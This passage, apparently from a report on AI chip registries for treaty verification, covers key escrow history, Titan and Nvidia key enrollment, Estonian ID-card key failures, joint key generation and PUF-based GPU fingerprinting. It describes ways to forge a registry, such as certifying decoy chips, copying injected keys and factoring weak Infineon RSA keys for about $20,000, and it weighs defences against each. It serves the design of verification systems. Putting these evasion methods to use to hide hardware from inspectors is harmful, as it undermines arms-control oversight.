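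The plan's weakness was that the keys depended only on the two secrets and the serial numbers. Anyone who obtained both secrets and had the classified encryption algorithm could recompute every key from that session. *Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, September 1994) describes a later procedure that mixed the agents' random seeds with arbitrary input that officers typed during the session. A workstation encrypted each half of a key before writing it to disk, using another key that required a number from each agent.

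The rules for the room had also become stricter. At least one officer from each agent had to be present throughout, and if one stepped out, everyone left and the officers double-locked the door. The officers watched the programming but were not allowed to do it. They carried the disks home in numbered, tamper-evident packages and logged the range of chip identifiers they had seen programmed. This is an insiders' account, since Denning was an outside reviewer of the system and Smid managed the program. They say they don't assess how effective the safeguards were.

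VLSI Technology made the first Clipper chips, and Mykotronx added the keys afterwards. A chip stolen on the way from VLSI would have lacked the common key that other Clipper chips needed to accept its calls. An AI accelerator that can do arithmetic straight out of the foundry would be usable if stolen at the same stage, unless its maker locked it as in CITADEL.

The witnesses protected the secrecy of the keys better than the accuracy of the records. By design, no person ever saw a key, so an officer couldn't tell by watching whether the key in the chip matched the halves on the disks. For AI chips, witnesses could easily fix this by having each chip sign a random number before it leaves the room and checking the signature against the new entry. The registry would hold only public keys, so there would be no secret halves to guard. The Clipper program had to store secrets because its purpose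 was to decrypt calls.

Speed would be a bigger obstacle. The programming device handled about 120 chips an hour, so one machine running around the clock would take 347 days to process a million accelerators. Modern test houses run many testers in parallel, and the witnesses would have to oversee all of them.

The choice of agents to hold the keys matters most for a treaty. The two agents, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a division of the Treasury, were both part of the US government. Splitting the keys between them guarded against a corrupt official at either one, but offered much less protection if the government as a whole decided to misuse the keys. A foreign government would have had no reason to feel reassured.

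### Who should run registration

People who propose registering AI chips disagree mainly about which government or organization should run the registry. Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis argued in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security should do it. The bureau would need cooperation from only two or three American vendors, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips. Tracking later transfers between foreign companies would be harder, because it would require greatly expanding the rule that applies US export controls to some goods made abroad, and Convergence Analysis expected allies to object. It also described the bureau as severely underfunded.

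Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would have the United States and its allies make the first record. They could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then add random audits and a paper trail that makes the latest holder responsible for any missing chip. None of the six companies is an independent test house, so if one such as King Yuan enrolled decoys at final test, the false entries would reach the registry through Nvidia's report, and auditors would have to find them.

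*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls for manufacturers to register their facilities with an international body and report what they make and sell, subject to surprise audits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a treaty under which states declare their AI chips, with identifiers and locations, and the machines that make chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have foundries, assembly and test firms, and end users all track chips, but leaves open how to add an identifier during production cheaply and without damaging the chip.

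*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) separates tracking chips through manufacture from recording who owns them. An international consortium would monitor each foundry from the start, and companies would move wafers and dies securely from one step to the next. A chip's identifier would go into a directory under its final owner's name only when the chip reached that owner. If a die vanished before then, the company that last held it would be responsible. This avoids the argument over who enrolls first, provided that somebody counts the dies at each handover and can punish a company that is missing any.

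Enrollment at the factory misses chips that companies have already sold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that these have to be found too, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's computing power becomes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say inspectors could locate chips either by checking owners' declarations in person or by monitoring foundries, and would then keep the chips under watch. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census built from chipmakers' sales records, but they warn that governments may be able to make companies falsify those records.

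### When the inspected state owns the foundry

Most of the checks in the table work because the parties want different things. They fail if the government being inspected controls the foundry, the chipmaker and the test house. The foundry could run extra wafers at night, the test house could report them as scrap, and the chipmaker could certify whatever it was told to, so all three sets of records would agree. CITADEL wouldn't help either, because the government would own the secure module and the ledger.

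Rival states would then need their own people at the factory, as the United States and the Soviet Union had at each other's missile plants. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping one person from each major bloc on site at all times, backed by cameras and strict access controls. They would have someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor, and would assign chips from each production line to test sites at random. A state would have to corrupt several sites, or the random assignment, to get decoys through testing. They also suggest locking some factory machines to a single approved chip design, so that switching to another would require the international body's authorization. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to check that a foundry makes only approved designs, or no more than an agreed number of chips.

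If the states can't agree on a part they both trust, each could make its own. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two security processors, one from each bloc, that locks itself if their outputs disagree. In a registry, each accelerator would then have two device keys, one enrolled by each side, and the state that owns the foundry couldn't forge the other side's key. It could still try to take the foreign processor off a genuine accelerator and attach it to a decoy. The two processors therefore need a tamper-proof enclosure that both sides trust, and Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several, each made by a different bloc.

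Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious about relying on the chip at all. They count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of features built into AI chips, and they consider comparing a scan of a finished chip with its published design an open research problem. Their alternative is to use equipment outside the chip that both sides have vetted, such as power meters and taps on the network cables. This equipment could reveal what a data center's chips are doing even if the chips' identities were false, although it too needs more research.

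A state may refuse to let foreigners near its most advanced production line for commercial or military reasons. Inspectors could instead enroll every package at the exit and test each one to confirm its type. This would give them a sound record of everything that left through that exit, but no record of chips that left through another exit or came from an undeclared foundry.

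## Recording cryptographic keys

When a factory enrolls a device key, it records only the public half in the registry. The record identifies a single chip only if the private half exists nowhere outside that chip. An inspector cannot confirm this from the record, so they also need to know how the factory made the key.

### Two ways to give a chip its key

A private key is a large secret number. Anyone who has it can calculate the public key, but nobody can practically calculate the private key from the public key. In RSA, an older and still common system, the secret consists of two random primes, *p* and *q*, and the public key contains their product, *N* = *pq*. In *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited*, Petr Švenda (2025), a security researcher at Masaryk University, estimates that recovering *p* and *q* from a properly random 2,048-bit *N* would take about 6.4 quadrillion years of processor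 time. Newer systems use elliptic curves. There the private key is a single random number *x* and the public key is *X* = *xG*, where *G* is a fixed, public point on a curve and *xG* means adding *G* to itself *x* times.

A chip can generate its own key pair and send out only the public key. Alternatively, a machine at the factory can generate the pair and write the private key into the chip, which engineers call key injection. Injection is faster, since a small chip can take minutes to find two large primes, and testing one machine's random numbers is easier than testing a million chips'. The drawback is that the machine has access to every private key it injects.

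Both methods leave the same record, so an inspector who tests the chip in a data center years later can't tell which one the factory used. Someone has to establish the method at the factory or find indirect signs of it in the keys.

### How Google enrolls its Titan chips

Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes how Google enrolls Titan, a small security chip that checks a server's startup software and proves the server's identity. Enrollment takes place at an outside test house, in a secure room with nobody in it. Cameras watch from all four corners, and the door is meant to open only in operational emergencies. Chips enter through one wall, and an automated handler presses each one onto a bed of pins that supply power. Each handler contains another Titan chip, called the Scribe, which runs the enrollment and sits under epoxy with tamper-evident markings. Keeping operators out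 of the room makes it much harder to swap a chip or attach a probe, but Google still depends on whoever watches the cameras.

The Scribe sends the new chip a program, and the chip uses a public key fixed in its permanent memory to check that Google approved it. Without this check, the test house could load its own program and write a secret of its choosing into the chip. The approved program uses the chip's random number generator to produce a secret and burns it into the fuses. The chip derives all its later keys from this secret. The Scribe never learns the secret, so the test house can't copy it. Google still has to trust that the generator's output is unpredictable.

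The chip then composes a message containing its public key and authenticates the message with a class key, a secret built into the circuit design, so it is the same in every chip of that design. A cheap device on the pins couldn't produce an acceptable message because it would lack the class key. But the key could leak from the foundry, which presumably works from a layout that contains it, or be extracted from a single chip, and either leak would expose every chip of the design.

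The Scribe reads the message and signs it with its own key before it goes into Google's registry database, so Google doesn't rely on the class key alone. Someone with a stolen class key could write convincing messages for 500 decoys, but would still need a working Scribe to sign them. Because each Scribe has a different key, Google could also tell which entries to doubt if it learned that someone had tampered with a particular Scribe.

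A thief would therefore want a Scribe's private key. Google registers each Scribe in an in-person ceremony, and the Scribe keeps its private key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so a Scribe that is unplugged and stolen can't sign. Each time it starts, a Scribe has to fetch from Google an encrypted copy of its key that no other Scribe can decrypt. At least *k* of *n* authorized people, called a "k-of-n quorum", must take part in setting up that copy when the Scribe is registered.

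The Clipper chip's escrow scheme was in effect a 2-of-2 quorum, so losing either agent's disk would have made the other useless. A common way to build a more forgiving quorum, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the secret *s* in a random polynomial:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

Person number *i* receives the value *f*(*i*). Any *k* values determine the polynomial and reveal *s*, while *k* − 1 values are consistent with every possible *s*. In a 3-of-5 quorum, two corrupt members can't act without a third, and the work can continue if any two members are absent.

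When a server joins Google's network, Google's systems look up its Titan chip's public key in the registry. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) adds that an offline certification authority, run by a quorum, holds the keys that protect the registry database. The authority can check a chip's request against the registry before issuing a certificate, so a decoy needs a registry entry to get one.

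These steps protect Google from the test house, but they do not protect anyone else from Google, which designs the chip, approves the program and owns the registry. Savagaonkar and Porter say that Google designed Titan's logic in-house to reduce the chance of hidden backdoors, but that would do little to reassure a rival government. The procedure also does not record chips that never reach the handler.

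Another limit, more important for accelerators, is that the identity belongs to the Titan chip and not to the processor or accelerator that may sit beside it on the board. If someone moved the Titan to a decoy board, its signatures would still be correct. Google Cloud acknowledges a related weakness in ordinary security chips, where an attacker can insert a device on the wiring between the chip and the processor, and says newer designs build the security functions into the processor. A key that identifies an accelerator should be on the same die as the circuits that do the calculations.

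### Nvidia's keys and certificates

Nvidia burns a unique identity key into the fuses of each accelerator chip during silicon manufacturing, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), which relies largely on the company's patents. Only one security processor on the chip can read this key. The chip signs reports about its own state with a second key, derived from identities embedded in the silicon. Gu and colleagues found a conflicting account of which processor produces the reports and couldn't resolve it because the design is closed. Their follow-up study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), still describes the system as proprietary and difficult to inspect.

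Edgeless Systems, a security company, likewise says in its guide *Nvidia Hopper H100* that every H100 has a private key burned into its fuses at production, and that Nvidia's certificate authority certifies the matching public key. This leaves open where the private key came from. A Titan chip generates the secret stored in its own fuses, but a tester could instead generate a key, burn it into the chip and keep a copy. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* says that identity keys are known only to the devices that sign with them, but it covers the network switches in Nvidia's GB200 systems. Even if the same is true of the accelerators, outsiders have to take Nvidia's word for it.

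Nvidia has published more about who signs the certificates, at least for the switches. Each switch tray contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard type of security chip. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* lists four levels:

| Level | Who holds the private key | What the key signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nvidia's root authority | The certificate of the level 2 authority |
| 2 | An authority at Nvidia's headquarters | The certificates of the facility authorities |
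| 3 | An authority for a manufacturing facility | The certificates of individual devices |
| 4 | The device itself | Reports about the device's own state |

The accelerators' certificates may be arranged differently. But any company that makes devices at several sites has a reason to want something like level 3, because otherwise every production line would depend on a connection to headquarters. Nvidia's network cards also get their last certificate at the factory, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*.

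To check a device, an inspector starts with the root authority's public key and verifies each signature down to the device. If they all verify, the facility signed this device's key, but it may not have looked at the device first.

Suppose the accelerators had a chain like this one, and the owner of our 10,000-chip data center had accomplices at the facility. The accomplices could sign the public keys of 500 decoys, or sign 500 spare keys for the owner to load into decoys later. They could inject keys into genuine chips, keep copies, and falsely certify that the chips had generated them. They could also certify a weaker chip model as a stronger one. The signatures on all these certificates would be genuine, so checking the chain more carefully wouldn't reveal the fraud.

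The accomplices couldn't sign in the name of another facility, so inspectors could trace the first decoy they found to the facility that signed it. Nvidia would then have to decide whether to withdraw that facility's authority. If the facility had certified 200,000 chips, withdrawing it would make the 500 decoys fail inspection, but also 199,500 genuine chips.

Spare keys are easier to catch if the inspector requires a registry entry as well as a certificate, as Google does. Comparing the registry with the foundry's output would then reveal the 500 extra entries, and publishing every certificate in a public log would let others make the same comparison. Detecting decoys enrolled in place of genuine chips would still require a type test.

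A second signer would also help. Nvidia's switch TPMs already have one, since each holds another key certified by the TPM's manufacturer. That certificate shows that the TPM is genuine, but not which machine it is in. Nvidia's network cards have spare slots where customers can install their own certificate chains. A specification by the Open Compute Project, an industry group, defines a "PKI owner" as any entity that issues identity certificates leading back to its own root key. Staff from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom were among the specification's contributors.

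A treaty body could use such an arrangement to test each accelerator and then add its own certificate for the chip's key. Accomplices at the facility could then no longer get a decoy accepted on their own. But if they had kept a copy of a genuine chip's private key, the treaty body's certificate would also cover the copy.

### Estonian keys made outside the card

Keys made outside the chip caused a scandal in Estonia. The chip in an Estonian identity card holds two private keys, one for logging in to services and one for legally binding signatures. After an ERR News opinion piece, *The Flaw in the Estonian ID Card*, questioned the system's security, Interior Ministry official Kivimägi responded in *Rebuttal*. He dismissed the concern that the state might hold copies of everyone's keys, because each card generates its own and the private half never leaves it. The manufacturer, Gemalto, was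 required by contract to have the cards generate their own keys, but it sometimes generated them outside the chip.

In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, Arnis Parsovs (2020) of the University of Tartu analyzed card certificates from Estonia's public repository and found several cases in which cards belonging to different people had the same key. The analysis didn't require access to the factory. Because matching public keys imply matching private keys, these people could impersonate each other when logging in and when signing.

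Coincidence can't explain two cards having the same key, because there are about 10<sup>305</sup> primes of 1,024 bits and each 2,048-bit key uses two of them. A broken random number generator could, since chips that start from the same "random" number will produce the same key. Kivimägi's article mentions a case in Taiwan where 104 cards out of 2 million had identical keys. So a shared key might mean that the manufacturer loaded one key into two cards, or that the cards were faulty.

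The rest of the evidence came from the way computers choose primes. Programs do this in slightly different ways, which leaves faint patterns in *N*. Švenda's group generated more than 60 million RSA key pairs with 22 software libraries and 16 types of smart card, and found that it could often tell from these patterns which library had made a public key. Small differences compound over many keys. Suppose, to use an invented number, that each key is on average only 1.1 times as likely to come from a factory program as from the card. For 1,000 keys together, the factory program is 1.1<sup>1000</sup> times as likely, or about 10<sup>41</sup>.

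The state asked Cybernetica, an Estonian security company, to check Parsovs's claim. According to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*, Cybernetica and the university's researchers found that 74,581 cards had keys made outside the chip. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica called the chance that the cards had generated them "microscopic". Most of these cards were not known to share a key with another card, but they were still a security problem because some machine had once held their private keys.

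According to ID.ee's official notice, *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, the affected cards were identity cards issued between 2011 and October 2014 and residence cards issued up to December 2014. Their holders had all renewed them at police service points between July 2012 and July 2017. Cards renewed from a home computer were unaffected, which suggests that the problem lay in the equipment at the service points. Postimees reported that Gemalto seemed to have stopped the practice after 2014, but the notice gives 2017 as the end of the renewals, so Postimees may have confused the cards' issue dates with their renewal dates.

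Parsovs found a separate flaw that matters for any registry. Some certificates contained a corrupted *N*, so a genuine card would fail a check against them. The corruption is also a security risk, because changing even one bit of *N* produces a more or less arbitrary number, which may have small factors and be easy to factor. In one case the corruption led to the full recovery of the private key. A registry can easily prevent both problems at enrollment by having the chip sign a random number and checking the signature against the certificate before storing it.

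Ansper guessed that the manufacturer injected keys, which its contract forbade, to save time. Generating a key on the card could take minutes or much longer, and people were waiting at the service points. In a September 2018 statement, Gemalto denied that it had breached its obligations.

Harrik, reporting on Parsovs's doctoral thesis for the Estonian science site Novaator, writes that security audits failed for all five years to notice that the manufacturer was generating keys outside the chips. Margus Arm of Estonia's Information System Authority explained that audits check whether a process meets its requirements, so they can't find a problem if the requirements are faulty. This explanation doesn't fit very well, because the requirement was sound. A better explanation is that the auditors examined procedures rather than the keys, where the evidence was. The police's own review found that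 the agency hadn't known about the practice either, even though it was happening on machines at police service points.

The state's response was slow too. Parsovs told the Information System Authority in February 2017, but Postimees says that the authority didn't take him at his word. The public learned of the problem in May 2018, when about 12,500 of the cards were still valid, and the police canceled their certificates from June 1. Officials knew of no misuse, but a signature made with a copied key is the same as one made with the card, and Ansper doubted that anyone could find out whether keys had been stolen.

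The police sued for €152 million, according to ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*. The University of Tartu's *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2022) reports that the case ended in 2021 with Gemalto agreeing to pay €2.2 million. Even a large penalty clause may not deter a manufacturer much if the state settles for less than 2 percent of its claim.

An accelerator registry could copy Parsovs's method by publishing its public keys and letting anyone search them for duplicates. But a cheat who makes a fresh key for each chip will leave no duplicates. The statistical test is also limited, because it depends on the quirks of RSA. An elliptic-curve private key is just a random number, so the public key carries no comparable trace of the program that made it. Estonia's cards have used elliptic curves since 2017 or 2018, so if a manufacturer injected keys into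 them today, researchers would have much less evidence to work with.

Publishing the keys can also help attackers. In 2017, after researchers found a different flaw in Estonia's cards, the government temporarily closed its public certificate directory so that attackers couldn't easily collect vulnerable keys.

### Weak keys from Infineon chips

In the 2017 case the chips had generated their own keys, as the rules required, but had done so badly. Infineon, a German chipmaker, had supplied the chips for about 750,000 Estonian cards. Švenda and his colleagues discovered that its method for finding primes quickly always produced primes of one form:

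*p* = *k* · *M* + (65537<sup>*a*</sup> mod *M*)

Here *M* is the product of the first 126 primes (for a 2,048-bit key), and only *k* and *a* vary. This form guarantees that none of those small primes divides *p*, so the chip tries far fewer candidates before it finds a prime. But *M* is nearly as long as *p* itself, so *k* has to be small, and *p* is far less random than it should be.

Trying every *a* would still be infeasible, because there are about 2<sup>254</sup> possibilities. According to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, the researchers replaced *M* with one of its divisors, which left only about 2<sup>34</sup> candidates. For each candidate, an algorithm by the mathematician Don Coppersmith can find the rest of the prime if the candidate is correct. The expected work for a 2,048-bit key fell from 6.4 quadrillion processor-years to about 140. The University of Tartu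 puts the average cost of breaking one key on rented computers at about $20,000. The owner of our data center could therefore copy 500 such keys for $10 million, which is probably less than 500 high-end accelerators would cost. The owner would need neither an accomplice at the factory nor access to the chips.

Anyone can identify these weak keys, because the remainders of *N* after division by small primes follow a recognizable pattern. A registry could run the test on each new public key and refuse the bad ones, as long as the flaw is already known. Independent researchers seem to find most such flaws. In a list of publicly reported weaknesses in security hardware since 1996, Švenda notes that academics and outside laboratories made most of the discoveries, and vendors rarely did. He adds that researchers get little access to the hardware, and can't obtain samples of the chip in Estonia's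 newer cards unless they sign an agreement that would stop them publishing the results.

Estonia fixed the cards without replacing them. The cards also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, which the flaw didn't affect, so an online update had each card generate a new key pair and obtain new certificates. Holders had until March 31, 2018 to update. A similar flaw in accelerators would force a registry to replace hundreds of thousands of correct reference values within months, which would make it easier to slip in 500 false ones. The registry could guard against this by having each chip sign its new public key with its old private key, but this would work only until outsiders could break the old keys.

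### Keys made by two parties

The Infineon chips generated their secret keys without outside input, and at Estonia's service points the manufacturer's machine generated the keys. In joint key generation, the chip and an outside party both contribute randomness, so the key is unpredictable if either contribution is. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues published such a protocol in 2013, and True2F, a 2019 design for login tokens, uses the same idea.

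A simple version with elliptic curves has four steps:

1. The chip picks a random number *x* and sends *X* = *xG*, which doesn't reveal *x*.
2. The outside party picks a random number *y* and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip uses *z* = *x* + *y* as its private key.
4. Both sides calculate the public key, *Z* = *X* + *yG*, and the outside party records it.

The outside party knows *y* but not *x*, so it can't calculate *z*. To illustrate with small made-up numbers, suppose the sums wrap around at 100. If the chip picks 41 and the outside party picks 77, the private key is 18. Someone who knows only the 77 can't tell what the key is, because the chip's number could be anything from 0 to 99.

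The chip sends *X* before it sees *y* because it could otherwise pick a private key in advance, perhaps one that its designer already knew, and choose *x* to make the sum equal that key. The outside party could still try many values of *y* until *Z* contained some pattern it wanted, so a fuller protocol makes that party commit to *y* before it sees *X*. RSA keys are harder to generate this way because a sum of random numbers is rarely prime. The chip instead looks for primes close to the combined numbers and proves, without revealing them, that it did so.

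Chips with the same broken generator would still get different keys, because the outside party sends each one a new *y*. Under a treaty, two rival states could each contribute a number, and the key would be unpredictable if either state was honest. Users would no longer have to trust the chipmaker to build a good random number generator, which neither the Titan procedure nor a certificate can guarantee.

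Joint generation can't show that the other party is a chip. Suppose an Estonian police server had taken part in generating each card's key. A machine at the service point could have answered in the card's place, picked *x* itself, received *y*, and then loaded *z* into the card. The police would have recorded a properly random public key while the manufacturer's machine held the private half. To rule this out, the answer has to come from circuits that the machine can't imitate, such as circuits already holding a secret, and whoever put the secret there must have done so honestly.

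*Provably Secure Chipcard Personalization, or, How to Fool Malicious Insiders* describes an older scheme that gives a card and its issuer the same secret key without letting a dishonest manufacturer learn it while personalizing the card. This should protect the key from a thief who copies data on the production line, but it probably would not help if the manufacturer had altered the card to leak the key.

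Even a well-made key may leak later. Švenda's list includes a 2024 discovery that Infineon security chips leaked information through their electromagnetic emissions, and a flaw in some Intel security modules that fixed part of a number that should be random in every signature. True2F also makes the token and the browser generate that number together, so a faulty token can't leak its key through its signatures. It can't stop an owner from taking a chip to a laboratory to extract the key. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's security model leaves out attackers who open the package and probe inside, because such attacks are highly impractical in the usual case of a cloud company and its customers. But a state that wanted to hide 500 accelerators would own the chips and could spend years on such attacks.

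Parsovs would prefer a system that stays secure even if the manufacturer is malicious. He told Harrik that threshold cryptography might provide one, though it needs much more research. With threshold cryptography, no single device holds the whole private key. Smart-ID, an Estonian login service that works this way, keeps one share of the key on the user's phone and another on a secure server, and a signature needs both. For accelerators, inspectors could keep the second share. A facility that had copied a chip's share couldn't sign without them, and they would have a record of every signature. The inspectors still couldn't tell whether a request came from the genuine chip or from a decoy with the copied share, although requests from both would give them reason to visit. A physical fingerprint would at least remove the need for a machine that writes the secret into the chip.

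## Recording physical fingerprints

A registry of physical fingerprints has to handle measurements that vary slightly from one reading to the next, and in most designs it has to keep the expected answers secret. It also relies on each pattern being an accident of manufacture, but a dishonest manufacturer can make chips whose patterns are not accidental.

### Why two readings never agree

The simple PUF described at the start uses a type of memory called SRAM. A few of its cells are so nearly balanced that random electrical noise decides their power-up value, which may be 0 on one reading and 1 on the next.

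Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, tested 28 microcontrollers, 14 each of two closely related models. They averaged 50 readings of each chip at 25 °C to make a reference, then compared new readings with it. About 4 percent of the bits differed at 25 °C. At 10 °C and 50 °C, an average of 5 to 8 percent differed, depending on the model, and the worst reading differed in 11.4 percent of its bits.

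An inspector who insisted on a perfect match would therefore reject nearly every genuine chip. The tolerance *t* in the rule *d*(*m*, *r*) ≤ *t* prevents this by allowing for some mismatched bits. Suppose a fingerprint has 256 bits, each with a 5 percent chance of changing between two readings of one chip and a 50 percent chance of differing between two chips. On average, a genuine chip will differ from its reference value in about 13 bits, and a different chip will differ in about 128.

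If the bits vary independently, the chance of rejecting a genuine chip is the chance that more than *t* bits change:

P(false rejection) = Σ C(256, *i*) · 0.05<sup>*i*</sup> · 0.95<sup>256−*i*</sup>, for *i* from *t* + 1 to 256

The chance of accepting a different chip is the chance that *t* or fewer bits happen to differ:

P(false acceptance) = Σ C(256, *i*) / 2<sup>256</sup>, for *i* from 0 to *t*

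Here C(256, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits out of 256. The table gives the results for three thresholds and shows what happens if 11.4 percent of the bits change, as in the worst microcontroller reading.

| Threshold *t* | Genuine chip rejected (5% of bits change) | Genuine chip rejected (11.4% change) | Different chip accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.9% | 96% | 3 × 10<sup>−48</sup> |
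| 40 bits | 6 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 1.6% | 1 × 10<sup>−30</sup> |
| 60 bits | 2 × 10<sup>−24</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> |

A threshold of 20 is too strict because it would reject about 190 genuine chips in a data center of 10,000, and decoys could hide among them. A threshold of 40 works in normal conditions, but it would reject about 160 genuine chips if every chip were as noisy as the worst reading. A threshold of 60 works in both cases, so it's better to choose the threshold for the noisiest conditions inspectors expect than for the average.

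A figure like 10<sup>−30</sup> isn't credible, because the bits aren't independent. Neighboring cells can be biased toward the same value, and heat affects many cells at once. *DUFT* (Imam, Zafar and Munir, 2026), which describes a scheme for authenticating small devices by their SRAM, starts from measured error rates and randomness instead of assuming ideal values.

Different chips may also differ in fewer than half of their bits. Spenke, Breithaupt and Plaga (2016), in *An arbiter PUF secured by remote random reconfigurations of an FPGA*, built a fingerprint circuit in which two signals race through 64 stages. An input called a challenge sets whether the signals swap paths at each stage, and a one-bit output called the response shows which signal won. They combined 100 responses into a fingerprint. Because the wiring layout was the same on every chip, the fingerprints of two chips differed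 in only about 30 responses. With a threshold of 12 differing responses, they calculated a false rejection rate of 7.2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> and a false acceptance rate of 2.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. If the chips had differed in half of their responses, the false acceptance rate would have been about 10<sup>−15</sup>.

A false-match rate of 2.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup> is low enough to check whether a chip is the one its owner says it is. But if investigators seized an unlabeled chip abroad and searched a registry of 100,000 entries for it, an average of 2.4 wrong entries would match.

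### Telling Nvidia GPUs apart

Accelerators already on the market can't be given a new fingerprint circuit, but software can measure the circuits they have. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) wanted a way to identify a chip during a location check without relying on its device key, which an owner with laboratory equipment might extract.

Tee and Happel's program runs on all of the GPU's processing units at once. One thread in each unit races to add 1 to a shared counter and records the number it found there, which shows its place in the race. Small hardware differences make some units reach the counter sooner than others, so the order varies from one GPU to the next. The inspector sends a random number, the seed, which determines which thread in each unit takes part and how long it waits, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Tee and Happel arrived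 at the program largely by trial and error, because Nvidia doesn't publish enough detail about how its chips work.

They tested it on 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud provider, running each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs for registration and two for verification, and combined the results over the possible ways of splitting the runs. They matched each verification run to the closest registered fingerprint with the same seed, measuring distance as the sum of absolute differences between entries. This identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5 percent). Using the better of two verification runs raised accuracy to 100 percent (interval 98.5 to 100 percent).

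The intervals are about as wide as 480 and 240 independent trials would give. But all the trials came from the same 24 chips, so the intervals mainly reflect how repeatable the measurements are on those chips, and are much less informative about how similar two other H200s might be.

Finding the nearest match is also easier than what an inspector needs to do. The method would have matched even an unregistered 25th H200 to one of the 24, so to reject an impostor, the inspector has to decide how close is close enough. *CPU-Auth* (Swift, 2024) does this for computers identified through a web browser. It times how their processors speed up and slow down, then accepts or rejects a device by comparing its similarity to a reference with a fixed threshold. Tee and Happel didn't report error rates for a threshold, but they found that runs on the same GPU occasionally differ a lot. This does little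 harm when finding the nearest match if the other GPUs are even further away. A threshold would either reject those runs or have to be loose enough to accept them.

A larger registry also makes false matches more likely. Suppose the researchers had set a threshold and found that none of the 276 pairs among the 24 GPUs fell within it. By a common rule of thumb, an event that doesn't occur in *n* trials could still have a probability of about 3/*n*, which here is about 1 percent. At that rate, an impostor would match about 1,000 entries in a registry of 100,000.

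To keep the chance of any false match below 1 percent, the false-match rate per pair would have to be below one in ten million. Showing this directly would take about 30 million pairs, which requires at least 7,700 GPUs. Tee and Happel expect that a larger registry would need more fingerprints per chip. Extra seeds would help a lot if their errors were independent, but two GPUs with similar hardware may produce similar fingerprints whatever the seed.

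The 2.9-second run is a problem for location checks. An owner who made the program run 1 percent faster, for example by overclocking, would save 29 milliseconds. Light travels about 8,700 kilometers in that time, so the owner could move the GPU more than 4,000 kilometers away and still answer on time.

In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) measured how long each of the L40's 142 processing units takes to read from a shared memory cache. The time ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on the unit and the part of the cache. Two L40s had nearly the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their patterns across the units differed enough for a classifier to tell them apart every time.

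Two GPUs are too few to show that every L40 is unique. Alpay and Başaran suspect that part of the pattern depends on which two units are disabled, since Nvidia enables only 142 of the 144 on each chip. There are 10,296 ways to leave out two units, so if nothing else varied, 100,000 L40s would average about ten chips per pattern.

### Challenge lists

If a chip had only one fingerprint, its owner could record the response at the first inspection, move the chip elsewhere and replay the recording. The registry therefore needs many challenges for each chip. At enrollment, someone sends the chip random challenges and stores each one with its response under the chip's name. At each inspection, the inspector sends a stored challenge, accepts the chip if the response is within the threshold, and never uses that challenge again.

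Spenke and colleagues warn that creating and maintaining such a list takes significant effort. In Tee and Happel's method, the eight registration runs for each seed take about 23 seconds. If inspectors used one seed a month for five years, they would need 60 seeds and about 23 minutes of measurement per GPU. A continuous location check that used one seed an hour would need 43,800 seeds over the same period, and enrollment would keep each GPU busy for nearly 12 days.

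A decoy could repeat the answers from a stolen list, so the registry has to keep unused challenges secret. That secrecy prevents outsiders from searching them for errors the way Parsovs searched Estonia's public keys. The registry could publish a hash of each challenge and response at enrollment, mixed with a random number so that nobody can guess the contents. After each inspection, the inspectors would reveal the pair they used, and outsiders could check that nobody had altered it. Under a treaty, two rival states could each enroll the chip with their own challenges and never show each other the lists.

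Secrecy doesn't help if the owner can work out the answers to challenges that he hasn't seen. He has the chip and can give it any challenge. A single SRAM has between a thousand and a billion addresses, according to Imam and colleagues, so he could read out the whole memory and keep a copy. The racing circuit has far too many possible challenges to copy, but its answers depend on only 64 pairs of delays. Spenke and colleagues found that machine learning could model it from about 2,000 challenges and responses, and they predicted its answers to random challenges with an error rate of about 1.4 percent. A forger with a model that accurate would get one or two answers in 100 wrong, well within a threshold of 12.

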